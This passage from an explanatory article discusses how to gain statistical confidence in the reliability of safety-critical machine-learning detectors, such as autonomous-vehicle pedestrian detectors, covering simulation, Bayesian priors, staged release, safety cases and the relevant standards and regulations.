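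These premises make a strong case that testing alone cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours for a detector that engineers keep updating. Butler and Finelli saw only two options: accept a less demanding target, or stop expecting experiments to prove that a system meets the original one. Most replies to this argument try to add evidence from other sources.

### Simulation and targeted scenarios

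Kalra and Paddock suggest supplementing test driving with simulation and scenario tests. A simulator can produce millions of scenes with perfect labels, including crashes too dangerous to stage. Its results carry over to the road only if the detector responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. If simulated pedestrians have sharper outlines than real ones at dusk, 3 million trials without a failure put an upper limit on the detector's failure rate only in simulation.

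Testing targeted scenarios reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose pedestrians in dark clothes on unlit roads make up one scene in 10,000. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 varied examples, its miss rate in such scenes is at most about one in 1,000. These scenes then contribute at most one miss per 10 million scenes overall. Ordinary sampling would need 30 million scenes to include as many examples.

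For this calculation, engineers must know how common the scenario is and choose examples that represent it fairly. They must still measure the risk in all other scenes separately, including scenes nobody listed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistical grounds for deciding when to stop such tests, how much risk remains and how faithful a simulation is.

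### Using what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a detector before they test it, perhaps how it was designed or how similar ones performed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of such knowledge. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

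Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that a detector fails at most once in a million trials, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with the first belief, there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 10,000. After $n$ flawless trials, the odds that the detector is acceptable are

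$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{(1-10^{-6})^n}{(1-10^{-4})^n}.$$

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 7,500 trials instead of 30,000. If the assessor began with only 50% confidence, it would take 29,700, so the prior knowledge would save almost no trials.

The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all $n$ previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method's chance of success, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 90% requires eight successes and no failures. In this example, each success would be a detector known to fail at most once in a million trials, and showing this by testing takes 3 million trials without a failure for each detector. The projects also have to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.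 A later study of the method, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), acknowledges that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

Salako and Muhammad found that missing details in the records can make even a cautious assessment too optimistic. They considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can fail through a false alarm or a miss. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor needed roughly 10 billion more flawless decisions if their model left out the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if it distinguished false alarms from misses. Under weaker prior assumptions, no number of further flawless decisions was enough to regain that confidence.

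They also examined doubts about whether successive decisions are independent. With these doubts, confidence rose at first as flawless decisions accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. This happened because a long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy, as they might over a thousand hours on one quiet motorway, which would be weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a city.

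### Monitoring after release

A company can release a detector in stages and use the record from each stage to justify the next. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal in which safe operation by a small fleet of cars supports a cautious prediction for a limited future period, and the company adds more cars as the evidence grows. This limits the harm if the detector is worse than expected, but only if the company notices failures and stops in time.

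Testers can notice mistakes only if they know the right answer. If a monitor lets a car continue and it comes too close to a pedestrian, the recording shows the mistake. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a collision. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, for example by simulation, and that the result depends on the model they use. Their own calculations assume that the labels are correct. Running a new detector in shadow mode, where its outputs are recorded but do not control the car, avoids part of this problem because the detector cannot change the events used to judge it.

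### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a pedestrian detector, the smaller claims might include a maximum miss rate in daylight, a maximum delay before the car recognises fog, and a speed at which the car can still stop if the detector fails. The case should state what would invalidate it, such as a new camera or a retrained network.

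A safety case can allow the detector a higher miss rate if it includes other safeguards. If a separate braking system prevents most collisions when the detector misses someone, the allowable miss rate may be high enough for engineers to test realistically. They then need evidence that the braking system works and that it doesn't fail too often at the same time as the detector. The second braking system in Uber's Tempe car could not have justified a higher miss rate, because it was switched off.

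Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a version is ready for release, and its crash statistics to check that judgement afterwards. This division is sensible because a new version has no crash record when the company has to decide.

Littlewood and Strigini were less optimistic about combining evidence. They accepted that a good development record and a long flawless test together justify more confidence than either alone, but calculated that the improvement is not dramatic. They also criticised engineers for combining such evidence informally. A safety case makes the argument easier to inspect, but it does not strengthen weak evidence, and several of its claims may depend on the same mistaken assumption about which scenes the car will encounter.

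### What rules and standards ask for

Salako and Muhammad describe complementary standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and grades them by severity, exposure and how easily someone can control them. ISO 21448 covers harm from the limitations of a system that is working as designed, such as a fault-free detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both to AI and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument. ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind such an argument.

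*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, but another part says it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The article sets no numerical requirement for accuracy or calibration. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Cars and aircraft mostly have their own regulations.

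The European aviation regulator, EASA, asked developers in its 2024 guidance to define the conditions in which a machine-learning model may operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI medical devices that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it after release. The agency also lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for specified changes to a model and for the tests each change must pass. This addresses the problem of updates, but only for changes the manufacturer has foreseen.

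A declared accuracy means little without the number of cases tested. If a supplier declares that its detector found all 60 guns in a test, the buyer can divide three by 60 and conclude that the detector might still miss one gun in 20.
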